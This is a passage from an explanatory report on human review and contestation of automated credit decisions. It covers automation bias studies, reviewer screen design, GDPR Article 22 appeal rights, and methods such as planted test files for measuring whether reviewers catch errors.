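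In the ordinary version, the suggestion and its explanation appeared at once. The researchers compared this with three "cognitive forcing functions", designs meant to keep people from accepting a suggestion too quickly. In the first, people answered before seeing the suggestion and could then revise their answer. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they had to click a button to see it.

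| Version | Right ingredient, all questions | Right ingredient, questions the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 56% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, people who were shown an explanation almost never found the right answer, while about half of those working without AI did. When people were forced to think, their success rate more than tripled but stayed well below that of people working without AI. Forcing people to think made no real difference to accuracy across all questions, so it probably also led them to reject some good advice.

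Every version that gave the suggestion also explained it, so the experiment cannot show how much of the fall from 49% to 8% came from the explanation and how much from the advice itself. Green cites other studies in which explanations raised people's trust in wrong recommendations, in one case even when the explanation was unrelated to how the algorithm worked.

The two meta-analyses seem to disagree. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference. In 2026, they found that people working with an AI improved more over people working alone when the AI gave explanations, though they call this an exploratory result that does not establish a cause. The newer finding does not show that explanations help people catch errors. If explanations make people accept more advice of every kind, and most of the advice is good, their average score goes up even though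 they find it harder to reject wrong advice, which is what the lender employs reviewers to do.

A reviewer needs information that could contradict the score. "Two missed payments: −16 points" explains the score and makes it look well founded. The date of birth on the card account, shown next to the applicant's own, might reveal that the account belongs to someone else and the score is wrong.

### Judging before or after the score

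The lender could hide the score until the reviewer has reached a decision, so that it cannot influence the reviewer's first judgment. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, however, answering before seeing the AI's recommendation did not work significantly better than waiting for it or clicking to see it.

Forcing people to think also has drawbacks. Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more from them than others did. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, warns that too much disruption can overload people and worsen their work. Reviewers who have to repeat an annoying step 50 times a day will look for a way around it.

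If a lender's reviewers are worse than the model at predicting who will repay, asking them for a full prediction before they see the model's only gives them a less accurate number to defend.

A better plan is to ask the reviewer first only about what they can judge better than the model. Before the score appears, the reviewer would answer whether all the entries belong to this applicant and whether the applicant has told us anything the form left out. The scorecard would still do the arithmetic. The evidence for dividing work like this is encouraging but thin. Only three experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis gave people and AI separate parts of a task from the start, and their average gain was not statistically significant. The 2026 analysis found better results where people and AI divided the work, but again it cannot show that the division caused them.

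### What to show beside the score

The screen should give most space to facts the model did not use or could not check. For the applicant who scored 35, these would include:

- the name, address and date of birth on each credit account, next to the applicant's own
- the two missed payments, with their dates and the lender that reported them
- the applicant's letter and any documents that came with it
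- the date of each record, so that old information looks old

The points for each input can go below this, where the reviewer will need them to write the refusal letter.

Most of the experiments leave out such evidence. Gaudeul and colleagues deliberately gave the professionals and the AI the same facts about each applicant. This makes the comparison clean but removes the main reason for having a reviewer. HIIG, a German research institute that has studied lending decisions, calls human judgment indispensable in ambiguous cases. That is convincing if the reviewer can resolve the ambiguity by finding out more, for instance by phoning the applicant.

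### How to show uncertainty

EDPS recommends confidence scores, which show the reviewer how sure the system is, but the experiments provide little evidence that they help. In one version that Buçinca and colleagues tested, the screen showed the AI's confidence whenever it was low, and people did no better than with the explanation alone. The 2024 meta-analysis also found no significant effect of confidence scores.

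A confidence score would also mislead the lender's reviewers about merged files. The score can be high even when a file combines two people's records, and a reviewer who sees "96% confident" is likely to check less closely a file that needs attention. A warning about the two dates of birth would be more useful. EDPS gives a similar example of a benefits system that hands a case to an employee when income records conflict with what the person declared.

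Uncertainty is probably more useful for choosing which files to open. In co-design workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), 12 computer scientists and psychologists checked an AI's marking of student tests and then sketched better screens for the job. One wanted to start with the answers the AI was least confident in marking, "where they need me most".

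### Whether disagreeing should take more clicks

Many screens would let a reviewer agree with one click but open a form if the reviewer disagreed. Some American agencies have gone further by requiring written reasons and a supervisor's approval for every override. Green lists these requirements among the practices researchers should evaluate.

Extra steps discourage reviewers from correcting mistakes, which is the usual objection to them, but they also discourage wrong corrections. Suppose a long form halves both kinds of reversal, so that the lender's reviewers catch 30 mistakes instead of 60 and wrongly overturn 45 sound refusals instead of 90. Total errors fall from 230 to 215 because most of the reversals were wrong, and in that situation almost anything that reduces the number of reversals will look like an improvement.

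But the improvement harms the people the review was for, since 170 applicants now remain wrongly refused instead of 140. A regulator might also see the form as evidence that the lender did not want reviewers to disagree. It would be better if both choices took the same effort and depended on evidence. The reviewer would tick the entries they had checked, then confirm or reverse the decision.

Two of the workshop groups instead removed the accept-or-reject decision for individual tests. Participants had 20 minutes for two exercises of 41 answers each, which is under 15 seconds an answer. Most began by re-marking every answer themselves and comparing the results, which they found inefficient and frustrating. Faas and colleagues used these findings to design a screen with a button for changing a mark but none for accepting it, so that people check selected answers and leave the rest.

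That suits a supervisor monitoring a system, but not a lender that relies on its reviewers to keep every refusal outside Article 22. The workshops also did not measure reviewers' accuracy, so they are better evidence of what reviewers find tolerable than of what makes them effective.

### Whether reviewers must type their reasons

The lender needs the reviewer's reasons anyway, to write an accurate refusal letter. But if reviewers have to type reasons only when they disagree, they can finish sooner by agreeing. Requiring a minute of typing for every file would take reviewers about 33 hours a month in total, and they would soon start pasting in the same sentence.

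A short structured record is a reasonable compromise. The reviewer selects the entry that decided the case and adds a sentence, such as "Card 4417 has a different date of birth." For a confirmed refusal, the sentence might be "Both payments match the applicant's bank statement." Either sentence is harder to write without opening the records. Structured reasons are also easier to count. In the system that Jerry and colleagues designed for medication instructions, repeated overrides of the same kind prompt supervisors to change the underlying rule. If 40 notes in one month mention a card with the wrong date of birth, the lender should fix how it matches credit files.

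### Correcting the data instead of the result

An override button changes only the outcome. If a reviewer approves the applicant who scored 35 after finding that the missed payments are someone else's, the payments stay on file and may cause the applicant's next application to be rejected.

Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, offers a fuller set of options. Intervenability means that people can step into an automated process, change what it does, and then let it continue. Herrmann describes several levels of intervention for decisions about individual cases, starting with rejecting a decision until new information arrives or changing it for that case. A person might also correct the data or move a threshold for that case, test the effects of changes, or alter the rules for certain future cases.

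For the lender, correcting the data is the most useful of these. The reviewer marks one missed payment as belonging to someone else, and the score rises from 35 to 43. That is still a refusal, so the reviewer checks the other payment, finds that it comes from the same card, and marks that too. The score rises to 51 and the application passes. The reviewer judges whose card it was, leaving the scorecard to calculate the effect. Because the approval follows from a documented correction, a manager can check it in seconds and has little reason to hold it against the reviewer.

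A reviewer should also be able to try a correction before saving it, and to undo it afterwards. Herrmann wants the screen to suggest possible interventions and make them quick to start, finish and revise. However, a reviewer should not be able to lower the pass mark to help an applicant they favour. The lender should leave thresholds and future rules to someone who can see their effect on all 10,000 applications.

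Some circumstances do not fit a data field. For example, an applicant's income may be low because they are on parental leave until next month. The lender still needs an ordinary override for such cases, perhaps with a second reviewer, because personal preference can influence these decisions most. Herrmann adds that if people keep having to intervene, the organisation should reconfigure or replace the system. The chapter is conceptual and reports no trial, so the lender would have to test whether reviewers use the extra controls well.

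### Two minutes or fifteen

Reviewing 2,000 refusals a month at two minutes each takes about 67 hours, less than half of one full-time job. At 15 minutes each, it takes 500 hours, or just over three full-time jobs. In two minutes, a reviewer can compare the dates of birth on two accounts. Reading a letter, checking a bank statement and phoning the applicant will take most of the 15 minutes.

There is little experimental evidence on the right pace. Wilson and colleagues' participants had less than a minute for each CV, which may be one reason they followed the AI so closely, but the researchers did not vary the time. The lender has to estimate how much the extra minutes would improve reviewers' decisions. Suppose the hurried reviewers are those who catch 30% of mistakes and wrongly overturn 5% of sound refusals, and that with 15 minutes they would catch 60% and wrongly overturn 3%.

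The lender could also have software select 400 of the 2,000 files for a slow review, choosing those with conflicting records or new evidence from the applicant. Suppose those 400 contain 120 of the 200 mistakes.

| Review | Hours a month | Mistaken refusals left | Sound refusals overturned | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| All 2,000, 2 minutes each | 67 | 140 | 90 | 230 |
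| All 2,000, 15 minutes each | 500 | 80 | 54 | 134 |
| 400 selected, 15 minutes each | 100 | 128 | 8 | 136 |

The rates are invented, and a lender would have to measure its own. On these figures, the two-minute review is the worst choice in the table, since the lender pays for 67 hours of work and gets 30 more errors than with no review. Moving everyone to 15-minute reviews takes another 433 hours and removes 96 errors, or about four and a half extra hours per error removed.

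Reviewing only selected files gives almost the same total in a fifth of the time. Among the selected files, three in ten refusals are mistakes instead of one in ten, so a reviewer who reverses one is much more likely to be right. Reviewers who caught only 30% of the mistakes in these files could overturn almost 13% of the sound refusals before doing more harm than good.

The drawback of selection is that no person sees the other 1,600 refusals, 80 of which are mistakes. In the EU, the lender needs an Article 22 exception for all 1,600. Selection leaves 128 people wrongly refused, compared with 80 if reviewers read everything slowly. A lender that cares more about wrongful refusals than about bad loans might reasonably pay for the 500 hours.

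The lender should not set any target pace for individual reviewers. An employee who must close four files an hour will spend too little time on difficult files and too much on easy ones. Several workshop participants felt bored or tired after only 20 minutes, and one group added reminders to take breaks.

### Replies to the sceptics

Green concedes that better task design may improve oversight, and considers it promising to have people decide before seeing the machine's advice. How much such design can help is unclear. With small changes to a screen, Buçinca and colleagues raised people's success rate when the machine's advice was wrong from 8% to 27%. In Wilson and colleagues' study, people who took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status before screening CVs were 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype. Neither change removed the machine's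 influence. Green also doubts that training can fully eliminate automation bias.

The meta-analyses support task design more than their headline results suggest. People added the most where they were better judges than the AI. A lender's reviewers may never predict repayment better than the scorecard, but they can be much better at working out whose card it was. Most of the experiments in the 2024 analysis had the AI and the person make the same complete decision, an arrangement designers should avoid.

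If a law requires a person to decide, the lender cannot use the AI alone, so the relevant comparison is between people with AI and people without it. People with AI did clearly better than people without it, although they often do worse than the AI alone.

Another reply is that review has purposes besides accuracy. Participants who marked tests in Faas and colleagues' study felt this. One said, "Somebody should be responsible for the grade", and did not think the AI could be. Green accepts that treating people as individuals requires human judgment where a decision involves ethics or context. On this view, an applicant on parental leave is entitled to have a person consider what the leave means, even if the scorecard is right more often.

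This reply is more convincing for dignity than for accountability, because putting a hurried reviewer's name on a refusal mostly protects the manager. To make someone answerable, the lender should also record who chose the model, the pace of review and the override rules.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical in *Humanwashing*. They compare the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, and advise readers to be suspicious whenever the human has no evident effect on decisions. They would ask what the reviewer can see, when the reviewer can step in, and whether stepping in makes any difference. These questions matter for dignity as well as accuracy. Even if the loan is refused either way, an applicant gets something from a reviewer who reads their letter that they don't get from a false claim that someone read it.

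## Giving people a way to contest the decision

A reviewer can read an applicant's letter only if the applicant has somewhere to send it. If the lender's software refuses all 2,000 applicants with no reviewers involved at the start, nobody at the lender will look at a refusal until the applicant objects. It therefore matters a great deal how easily people can object and what happens when they do.

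### Three safeguards and what each one needs

If this lender relies on a contract or on consent, Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives applicants "at least" the right to obtain human intervention from the lender, express their point of view, and contest the decision (*CHAPTER III Rights of the data subject*, reproduced on the UK's legislation website).

Human intervention means that someone with the power to change the decision reviews the case, so a call centre employee who can only read out the refusal does not qualify.

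Applicants who express a point of view add information missing from the file, and they don't have to show that anyone made a mistake. Someone on parental leave may accept every figure in the letter and just want the lender to know that their full salary resumes next month. Contesting goes further, because the applicant says the refusal was wrong. The lender then has to reconsider it and either change it or defend it.

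| Safeguard | What the applicant does | What the software must do | What can happen with a general complaints form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human intervention | Asks for a person | Put the loan file in front of someone who can approve it | A customer service employee replies but cannot open the file |
| Point of view | Writes an explanation and adds documents | Show both in the loan file, beside the score | The documents stay in the complaints system |
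| Contest | Says the refusal was wrong | Reopen the decision, start a deadline, and record a result with reasons | The employee closes the complaint and the refusal stands |

A lender with such a form could answer every complaint politely within two days without providing any of the safeguards. A tester can check for this by submitting a complaint with a bank statement attached and seeing whether the statement reaches someone who can approve the loan.

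Lenders that hire reviewers must still give applicants for consumer loans in the EU a way to contest the decision. Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive, reproduced by Lawplayer, gives applicants an explanation, a chance to express their view, and a review of both the assessment and the decision, even if an employee with real influence refused the loan.

### Evidence that can overturn a refusal

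Huang and Grote define contestability as giving people information they can use to demand that a decision be revoked. They point out that errors sometimes come from outside the model's internal logic. This was the case with the merged credit file, where the scorecard's calculation was correct but used someone else's payments.

For this reason, *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) considers evidence other than explanations of the model that would justify overturning a decision. People can also appeal to ethical norms the decision-maker has committed to. If the lender has promised not to penalise parental leave, an applicant can hold it to that promise even when all the figures are correct. The paper does not settle who should provide the evidence. For a loan, both sides have to, since the lender has the credit entries and the applicant has the bank statements.

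In the court cases that *Beyond Explanation* (2026) analysed, access to evidence strongly predicted who won. People with good evidence may also have had better lawyers, and people with hopeless cases rarely sue, so the evidence itself probably had a smaller effect than this correlation suggests.

The same paper lists ways in which challenges fail, including appeals with no clear criteria for success. The lender can avoid this by listing on the appeal form the grounds on which its reviewers overturn a refusal. The form also needs an "anything else" box where applicants can give reasons the lender did not foresee.

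### From the letter to the form

The link for contesting the decision should appear in the refusal, next to the reasons, and on the page where applicants check their application's status. It should open the applicant's case with the name and reference number already filled in. People who received the refusal by post need a phone number and a paper form.

Even large companies can get the appeal form wrong. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not appear to let users explain their appeals or add evidence, according to RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster. Meta, which owns both platforms, has now promised to add a text box and let users attach up to three files, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). The Commission made the promises legally binding on 30 November 2026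 and gave Meta four months to carry them out.

Three files may be enough to appeal the deletion of a photo. The applicant with the merged credit file could need four: an identity document, a letter from the card company and two bank statements. The lender should base its limit on what successful appeals contain.

An appeal about wrong data should also count as a request to correct the data, because correction is a separate right under the GDPR. Otherwise the applicant has to fill in a second form to get the false entry removed. After a correction, the lender should tell the applicant the new score, even if it still refuses the application.

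### While the case is open

Article 22(3) does not require the lender to suspend the decision during a review. A lender can suspend a refusal without paying out the loan by keeping the application open, holding the advertised interest rate, and not recording the refusal where other lenders would see it. Without these steps, an applicant who wins the review may get a worse loan than they should have had originally.

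Pausing a decision while it is contested matters more when the decision takes away something the person already has, such as a driver's account. The Fair Credit Billing Act, an older American law studied in *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021), shows that this can work. It lets cardholders withhold payment of a disputed charge while the card company investigates. However, some people will dispute a sound decision just to gain time. A platform could reasonably keep a driver's account blocked during a dispute over a report of assault, but it has less reason to do so over low ratings.

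### The review, the deadline and the answer

The person who decides the appeal should not have worked on the original decision. At this lender no employee works on the original decision, but a reviewer may still report to the manager who set the pass mark. Ideally, appeals staff would report to someone else and have no lending targets.

They also need time. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (2026) analysed 27 appeals from an e-commerce business, 19 of which succeeded:

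| Average per appeal | Successful | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Investigative actions | 4.89 | 2.00 |
| Recorded facts | 15.68 | 11.67 |
| Analytical findings | 5.00 | 3.33 |

The paper concludes that successful appeals require deeper investigation. Some of the others may have failed because the reviewer stopped after two steps, before reaching the fact that would have changed the result. The sample is tiny, and its 70% success rate doesn't show how often appeals succeed in general, because the researchers used these cases as test data. But if an action takes about six minutes, five take half an hour, and the lender could sensibly start with that figure when planning staffing.

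The GDPR's deadline for explanations, one month or up to three in complex cases, also applies to requests under Article 22. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to adopt into national law by 2 December 2026, gives platforms two weeks to respond when a worker asks for a decision to be reviewed. A lender should aim for closer to one week, since applicants may be about to lose a house or sign a more expensive contract elsewhere. The software should send overdue cases to a manager.

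The answer has to deal with what the applicant sent. For the applicant who scored 35, it might read:

> You told us that both missed payments on your file were wrong. The card company has confirmed that your May payment arrived on time, so we have removed that entry and your score has risen from 35 to 43. The company has no record of a payment in June, and your bank statement does not show one. Your score is still below the 50 you need, so we have not changed our decision. Anna Berger reviewed your case on 9 December 2026.

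Below this, the letter should name the body the applicant can go to for each kind of dispute, so that applicants do not spend months with the wrong one. A data protection authority can decide whether the lender broke the GDPR and order it to correct data, but it will not usually decide whether someone is a good credit risk. The out-of-court dispute bodies that the Consumer Credit Directive requires may be more useful for a dispute about the loan itself.

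### Appealing afterwards or opting out beforehand

California lets businesses choose between offering an opt-out beforehand and an appeal afterwards, but the two help different people.

Applicants must decide whether to opt out before they know anything is wrong. The applicant with the merged file expects approval and has no reason to wait several days for an employee. If 5% of applicants opt out, and those who would be mistakenly refused are no more likely to do so than the rest, employees will decide 500 applications, including only ten of the 200 that would have been mistakenly refused. Some of those ten will still be refused, because the employee reads the same merged file.

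An opt-out is still better for people who object to a machine judging them at all. It also helps applicants who know in advance that the form does not suit them, for instance because they are on parental leave or have just moved from another country.

Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023) suggest in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* that one reason people like human reviewers is that they expect a human to be easier to influence than an algorithm. They found that participants with a greater desire for control over their lives preferred human review more strongly. The popularity of human review is therefore poor evidence that it is accurate. If humans are in fact easier to influence, human review also favours people who write persuasive letters. Publishing the grounds for reversal reduces this advantage, because a reviewer who must find a problem such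 as a wrong entry or a missing payslip is less able to reward good writing.

The lender could let everyone appeal and also offer a narrower opt-out on the application form, through a question such as "Is there anything about your income that this form has no room for?" If 3% of applicants said yes, employees would decide 300 applications a month, which would take 50 hours at ten minutes each. These are also the cases in which a person is most likely to have information that the scorecard doesn't include.

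### Fifty-six cases

Suppose that 10% of the 200 wrongly refused applicants contest the decision, along with 2% of the 1,800 whom the lender rightly refused:

cases = 0.10 × 200 + 0.02 × 1,800 = 20 + 36 = 56

Reviewing them at half an hour each takes the lender 28 hours a month. If its reviewers never make a mistake, they correct 20 wrongful refusals and leave 180 uncorrected.

People who contest are a much better group to review than refused applicants as a whole, because more than a third of them were wrongly refused. Reviewers who spotted only half the mistakes among these cases would correct ten. They could wrongly approve up to ten of the other 36, or about 28%, without increasing the total number of errors. If the same reviewers read all 2,000 files, they could overturn only about 5.6% of the sound refusals before errors increased. Appeals therefore make good use of reviewers' time,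 but they reach very few people.

Appeal results are also easy to misread. A manager who divides 20 successful appeals by 2,000 refusals will get an error rate of 1%, when the real rate is 10%.

A clearer letter and a shorter form would help. If they raised the two rates to 40% and 4%, the lender would receive 152 cases, spend 76 hours on them, and correct at most 80 mistakes, four times as many as before. At least 120 people would still have no loan because of an error.

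The successes are also spread unevenly. Suppose half of the 200 have a relative or adviser who helps with official letters, and 15 of these 100 people contest, while only five of the other 100 do. The overall rate is still 10%, but people with help are three times as likely to get their mistake corrected.

### What one person's challenge cannot repair

*Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons and colleagues, 2021) found that most responses to an Australian discussion paper on AI assumed people should contest an algorithm's decision through the same processes as a human's. That is reasonable for the person who appeals, but an employee who misreads one file has made one mistake, while software that confuses people with the same name repeats the mistake every month. An appeals team that treats each case as a one-off will keep correcting the same error without fixing the software.

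Contesting one decision can also uncover systemic errors, as Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* argues about government systems. Suppose 60 of the lender's 200 mistakes arise because its software matches credit files by name alone. About six of the 20 successful appeals will involve this fault. If the lender then searches all its refusals for the same fault, it can correct the other 54 without waiting for complaints, raising the number of corrected mistakes from 20 to 74.

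Before changing the matching rule, the lender should test the new version on old files to see whether it breaks any correct matches. Herrmann describes a plant operator who does something similar with pump warnings. After raising the alarm threshold, the operator checks whether past warnings that proved correct would still have gone off.

Some faults don't show up in individual appeals. If the scorecard deducts too many points from everyone in one postcode, each applicant sees only their own deduction, while a group can compare deductions. Under Article 80 of the GDPR, people can ask a non-profit organisation to complain for them, and the Uber case began when 171 French drivers did this. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, a law article, goes further and calls for several forms of a group right to contest AI systems. With such a right, residents of the postcode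 could challenge the deduction itself. It also raises the question of who speaks for the group, especially if removing the deduction would mean higher interest rates for other borrowers.

An employer can audit decisions without waiting for someone to complain. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes software that queries a hiring system twice for each decision to find out whether stand-ins for protected characteristics, such as race or sex, lowered a candidate's score. An employer can run the software on all the decisions from a given period and give an auditor a ranked list of suspicious ones. The employer can also run it on each decision as it happens and send a suspicious rejection to a person before it becomes final.

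The paper suggests that rejected candidates could receive the result, including how many points they lost because of the stand-ins. Few employers will volunteer a letter that effectively admits fault, and an employer that found such a deduction ought to fix the decision first. It is therefore more promising to run the check before rejecting anyone. A lender could adapt the check for the postcode problem, but it would not detect the merged credit file, because that error is unrelated to protected characteristics.

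Kaminski and Urban argued for an individual right to contest decisions in addition to system-wide regulation, at a time when American proposals focused on such regulation. The lender's example supports having both, because each catches mistakes that the other misses.

Alfrink and colleagues also treat contestability as broader than an appeal. Their design framework has five features: built-in safeguards, controls over individual decisions, explanations, requests for human review, and tools for outside scrutiny. They would also involve affected people during development, when applicants could object to the postcode before anyone was refused a loan because of it. The list is useful for checking what a plan has left out. But *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023), their later design study, acknowledges that nobody had validated the framework and that it lacked guidance and examples for practitioners.

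### How the route fails

Offering an appeal process does not guarantee that people can use it. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) cites a study by Myers West in which most online platforms let users appeal content removals, but the 230 users who appealed had difficulty with the process.

Sometimes the form itself is hard to reach. Before the Commission intervened, Meta's users needed 11 to 20 clicks to reach its tool for reporting illegal content. Meta has agreed to cut this to two and to remove emotionally manipulative language, including prompts to consult a lawyer first. These changes apply to reports of illegal content, not appeals, but a lender could discourage applicants in the same ways, for instance by warning them that a review "may affect your credit options".

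Identity checks are harder to judge, because the lender must not discuss a loan with a stranger. But the applicant has already proved who they are, and the GDPR lets the lender ask for more only if it has reasonable doubts. A code printed in the refusal letter will usually be enough. Asking for a passport photo at the start, again with the evidence, and once more before the answer mostly excludes applicants who are tired or have an old phone.

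| Failure | What the applicant experiences | Sign that the lender can look for |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden link | Finds only a help page or a general contact form | Very few appeals, and phone calls asking how to appeal |
| Repeated identity checks | Has to upload the same document again | Many people start the form and stop at the same step |
| Second automated answer | Gets a refusal within minutes, in the same words as the first | Replies at three in the morning, with no record of an employee opening the file |
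| Reviewer sees only the original score | Gets an answer that ignores the new evidence | Unopened attachments, and appeals with documents that succeed no more often than appeals without |

Applicants can find it hard to tell when software has answered their appeal, since it can now write a fluent personal letter and sign it with an employee's name. The lender may use software to sort appeals or to rerun a score after a correction, and applicants won't object to an instant approval. But an employee must read what the applicant sent before the lender refuses again.

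A low number of appeals is the easiest of these signs to explain away. If only three of 2,000 refused applicants appeal in a month, a manager may conclude that the other 1,997 accept their refusals. The lender can check by phoning 50 of them and asking whether they knew they could object.

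## Testing whether explanation and review work

An assessor needs tests with known right answers to find out whether applicants understood the refusal letter and whether a reviewer would notice a mistake in their file. Phoning 50 refused applicants can't show either of these, though it can show whether people know they may object. The assessor should run the tests before launch and repeat them while the system is in use, because the staff, the applicants and the model all change.

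| Safeguard | Before launch | In service |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Volunteers read refusal letters, some with a data error | Calls to a random sample of refused applicants |
| True reasons | Change the stated input in test cases and rerun the model | The same for a sample of letters already sent |
| Human review | Reviewers work through files with known errors | Planted files among real ones, and a second look at reversals |
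| Contesting | Volunteers try to start an appeal from the letter | Counts, waiting times and results, and an audit of people who did not appeal |

### Whether people can use the explanation

Under the Dutch data protection authority's draft guidelines, as described in Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*, an explanation should let people check that the data are accurate and lawfully processed, and then exercise their rights, including the right to challenge the decision. An assessor can test a refusal letter against this criterion by asking its reader three questions: What was the main reason for the refusal? Is anything in the data wrong? Would you contest the decision?

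The assessor can mark answers to the last two only by knowing which letters contain an error. Suppose 60 volunteers agree to let the lender write them a mock refusal based on their own finances, and the assessor adds a missed payment from somebody else's card to 30 of the letters. If 24 of those 30 people name the false entry and say they would contest, the letter seems to work. But if 12 of the other 30 also report an error, the letter is making people suspicious without helping them check. The assessor would not discover this if every letter contained an error.

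Where possible, volunteers should read about their own money, because they will recognise their own cards but not a stranger's. They still have less at stake than someone who needs the loan, so once the system is running, the lender should ask real applicants what the main reason for the decision was and compare their answers with the log.

### Whether the stated reason is the real one

For this test, the assessor takes a sample of letters, loads the stored inputs and the model version that produced each result, changes the input cited in the letter as the reason, and reruns the model. The assessor should record the score as well as the outcome, because removing one of two missed payments can raise the score without reversing the refusal. If the score does not change, the stated reason is probably false, unless that input matters only in combination with another.

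The assessor should also change inputs that the letter leaves out, such as the postcode. If one of them moves the score more than the stated reason does, the letter omits the main reason.

An assessor can't rerun a human reviewer in the same way. A rough substitute is to give different reviewers two versions of a file that differ only in the factor given as the reason for refusal, such as a recent fall in income. If reviewers refuse the version with steady income just as often, the fall in income probably wasn't why they refused. One pair proves little, because two people may disagree about any file, so the assessor would need several dozen pairs.

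### Planting errors and counting how many reviewers catch

Airport security already tests people this way. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) gives the example of Threat Image Projection, software that adds fictional threats to X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they spotted them.

A lender can do the same with fictional applicants. It copies old files, changes the names, and adds one known fault to each, such as another person's card. Two people should agree beforehand on the right answer for each file. A reviewer must be able to find the fault using the records and permissions they normally have.

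Spain's AESIA keeps deliberate errors out of live systems because of the danger they pose. Using fictional applicants avoids most of that danger, provided the software never sends their letters or reports their refusals to a credit agency. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, includes regularly planting anomalies where this harms neither individuals nor the reviewers' performance. The institution should record the reviewers' accuracy and speed each time.

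Suppose the lender plants 50 faulty files and its reviewers catch 15, or 30%. With so few files, luck could have moved the figure a good deal. A standard formula for the 95% interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where p is the share caught, n is the number of planted files and z is 1.96. Here that gives (0.338 ± 0.133) ÷ 1.077, or about 19% to 44%.

| Planted files | Caught | 95% interval |
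|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15 | 19% to 44% |
| 100 | 30 | 22% to 40% |
| 200 | 60 | 24% to 37% |
| 800 | 240 | 27% to 33% |

The lender needs about four times as many files to halve the width of the interval. The width matters because sound refusals outnumber mistaken ones nine to one, so even a low rate of wrong reversals can cancel out the mistakes that reviewers catch. Reviewers who catch 19% of mistakes reduce total errors only if they wrongly overturn fewer than 2.1% of sound refusals. For reviewers who catch 44%, the limit is 4.9%. If the true rate of wrong reversals is 3%, a test with 50 files is too small to show whether the review helps.

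The formula also assumes that each file is an independent trial. If five reviewers read ten files each and one of them is much worse than the others, the formula understates the uncertainty.

The catch rate for each kind of error is often more useful than the overall rate. For example, reviewers might catch 12 of 20 merged credit files, 3 of 15 files with missing income, and none of 15 files with a debt that the applicant had already repaid. The lender would then know to show the date of each debt more clearly. The overall rate of 30% depends on this mixture of errors, and real mistakes may come in different proportions.

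A reviewer who approved every applicant would catch all 50 planted errors, so the lender also has to measure how often reviewers reverse correct refusals. Planting correct refusals is a poor way to do this. If reviewers reversed one of 50, the estimated rate would be 2%, with a confidence interval from 0.4% to 10%, which is too wide to use. The lender will learn more by examining the refusals its reviewers reversed in real cases.

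### Why the override rate misleads

Many organisations will report how often reviewers change the result, because the software counts this automatically. Suppose a lender's reviewers changed 150 of 2,000 recommended refusals, or 7.5%. All three groups of reviewers below have that override rate, and without review the lender would have made 200 errors.

| Reviewers | Mistaken refusals corrected | Sound refusals overturned | Errors afterwards |
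|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 120 | 30 | 110 |
| Hurried | 60 | 90 | 230 |
| Picking files at random | 15 | 135 | 320 |

Setting reviewers a reversal target of 10%, the true share of mistakes, would not fix this. They could meet it by reversing 200 files at random, which would leave 360 errors.

What separates the three groups is the accuracy of their overrides. Each correct reversal removes an error and each wrong one adds an error, so review reduces the total only if more than half of the reversals are right. The lender can give the 150 reversed files to someone with more time, who may phone the applicant or the card company. If 60 turn out to be right, the share is 40%, with an interval of about 32% to 48%. The whole interval is below half, so the lender can be fairly sure that its review is adding errors. (The break-even share is lower if the lender considers wrongful refusals worse than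 bad loans.)

A low override rate is just as hard to interpret. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, according to the EDPS. Baum and Laux note that watching a system and deliberately not intervening can be real oversight if the person would have stopped a defective output. Reviewers can test this by planting an error and checking whether the person stops it.

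The UK regulator (the ICO) advised organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output (Data Protection Report, *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making*, 2019). The law may treat these reviewers' decisions as solely automated.

Time per case is useful alongside the other measures. A reviewer who confirms refusals in 40 seconds is probably not reading the cases if they miss nearly every planted error, but if they catch most of the errors, they may simply be good at the job and the lender should not intervene.

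The EDPS also suggests testing people periodically without the automated system. The lender could give some reviewers the planted files with the score hidden. If those reviewers catch 50% and colleagues who see the score catch 30%, the score is probably discouraging people from checking the files themselves.

### Whether people can contest

Before launch, an assessor can give 20 volunteers a refusal letter and ask them to start an appeal on their own phones. The assessor records how many reach the appeal form, how long they take and where the others give up. After launch, the lender should count how many refused applicants open the form and how many submit it. It should also measure the typical wait for an answer and the wait for the slowest tenth of answers.

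Like the override rate, the share of appeals that succeed must be interpreted with caution. If it falls from 36% to 10%, the model may have improved, the reviewers may have become stricter, or a clearer appeal link may have led more people with weak cases to appeal.

None of these figures covers people who don't appeal. If 56 people appeal and the reviewers correct 20 mistakes, 180 mistakes remain among the 1,944 who did not appeal, but the lender doesn't know that number. It can estimate it by choosing 200 of these people at random and spending half an hour reviewing each file. This takes 100 hours and should find about 19 mistakes. The interval for all 1,944 would be roughly 120 to 280 mistakes, which is wide, but much better than assuming that the refusals were right because nobody appealed them.

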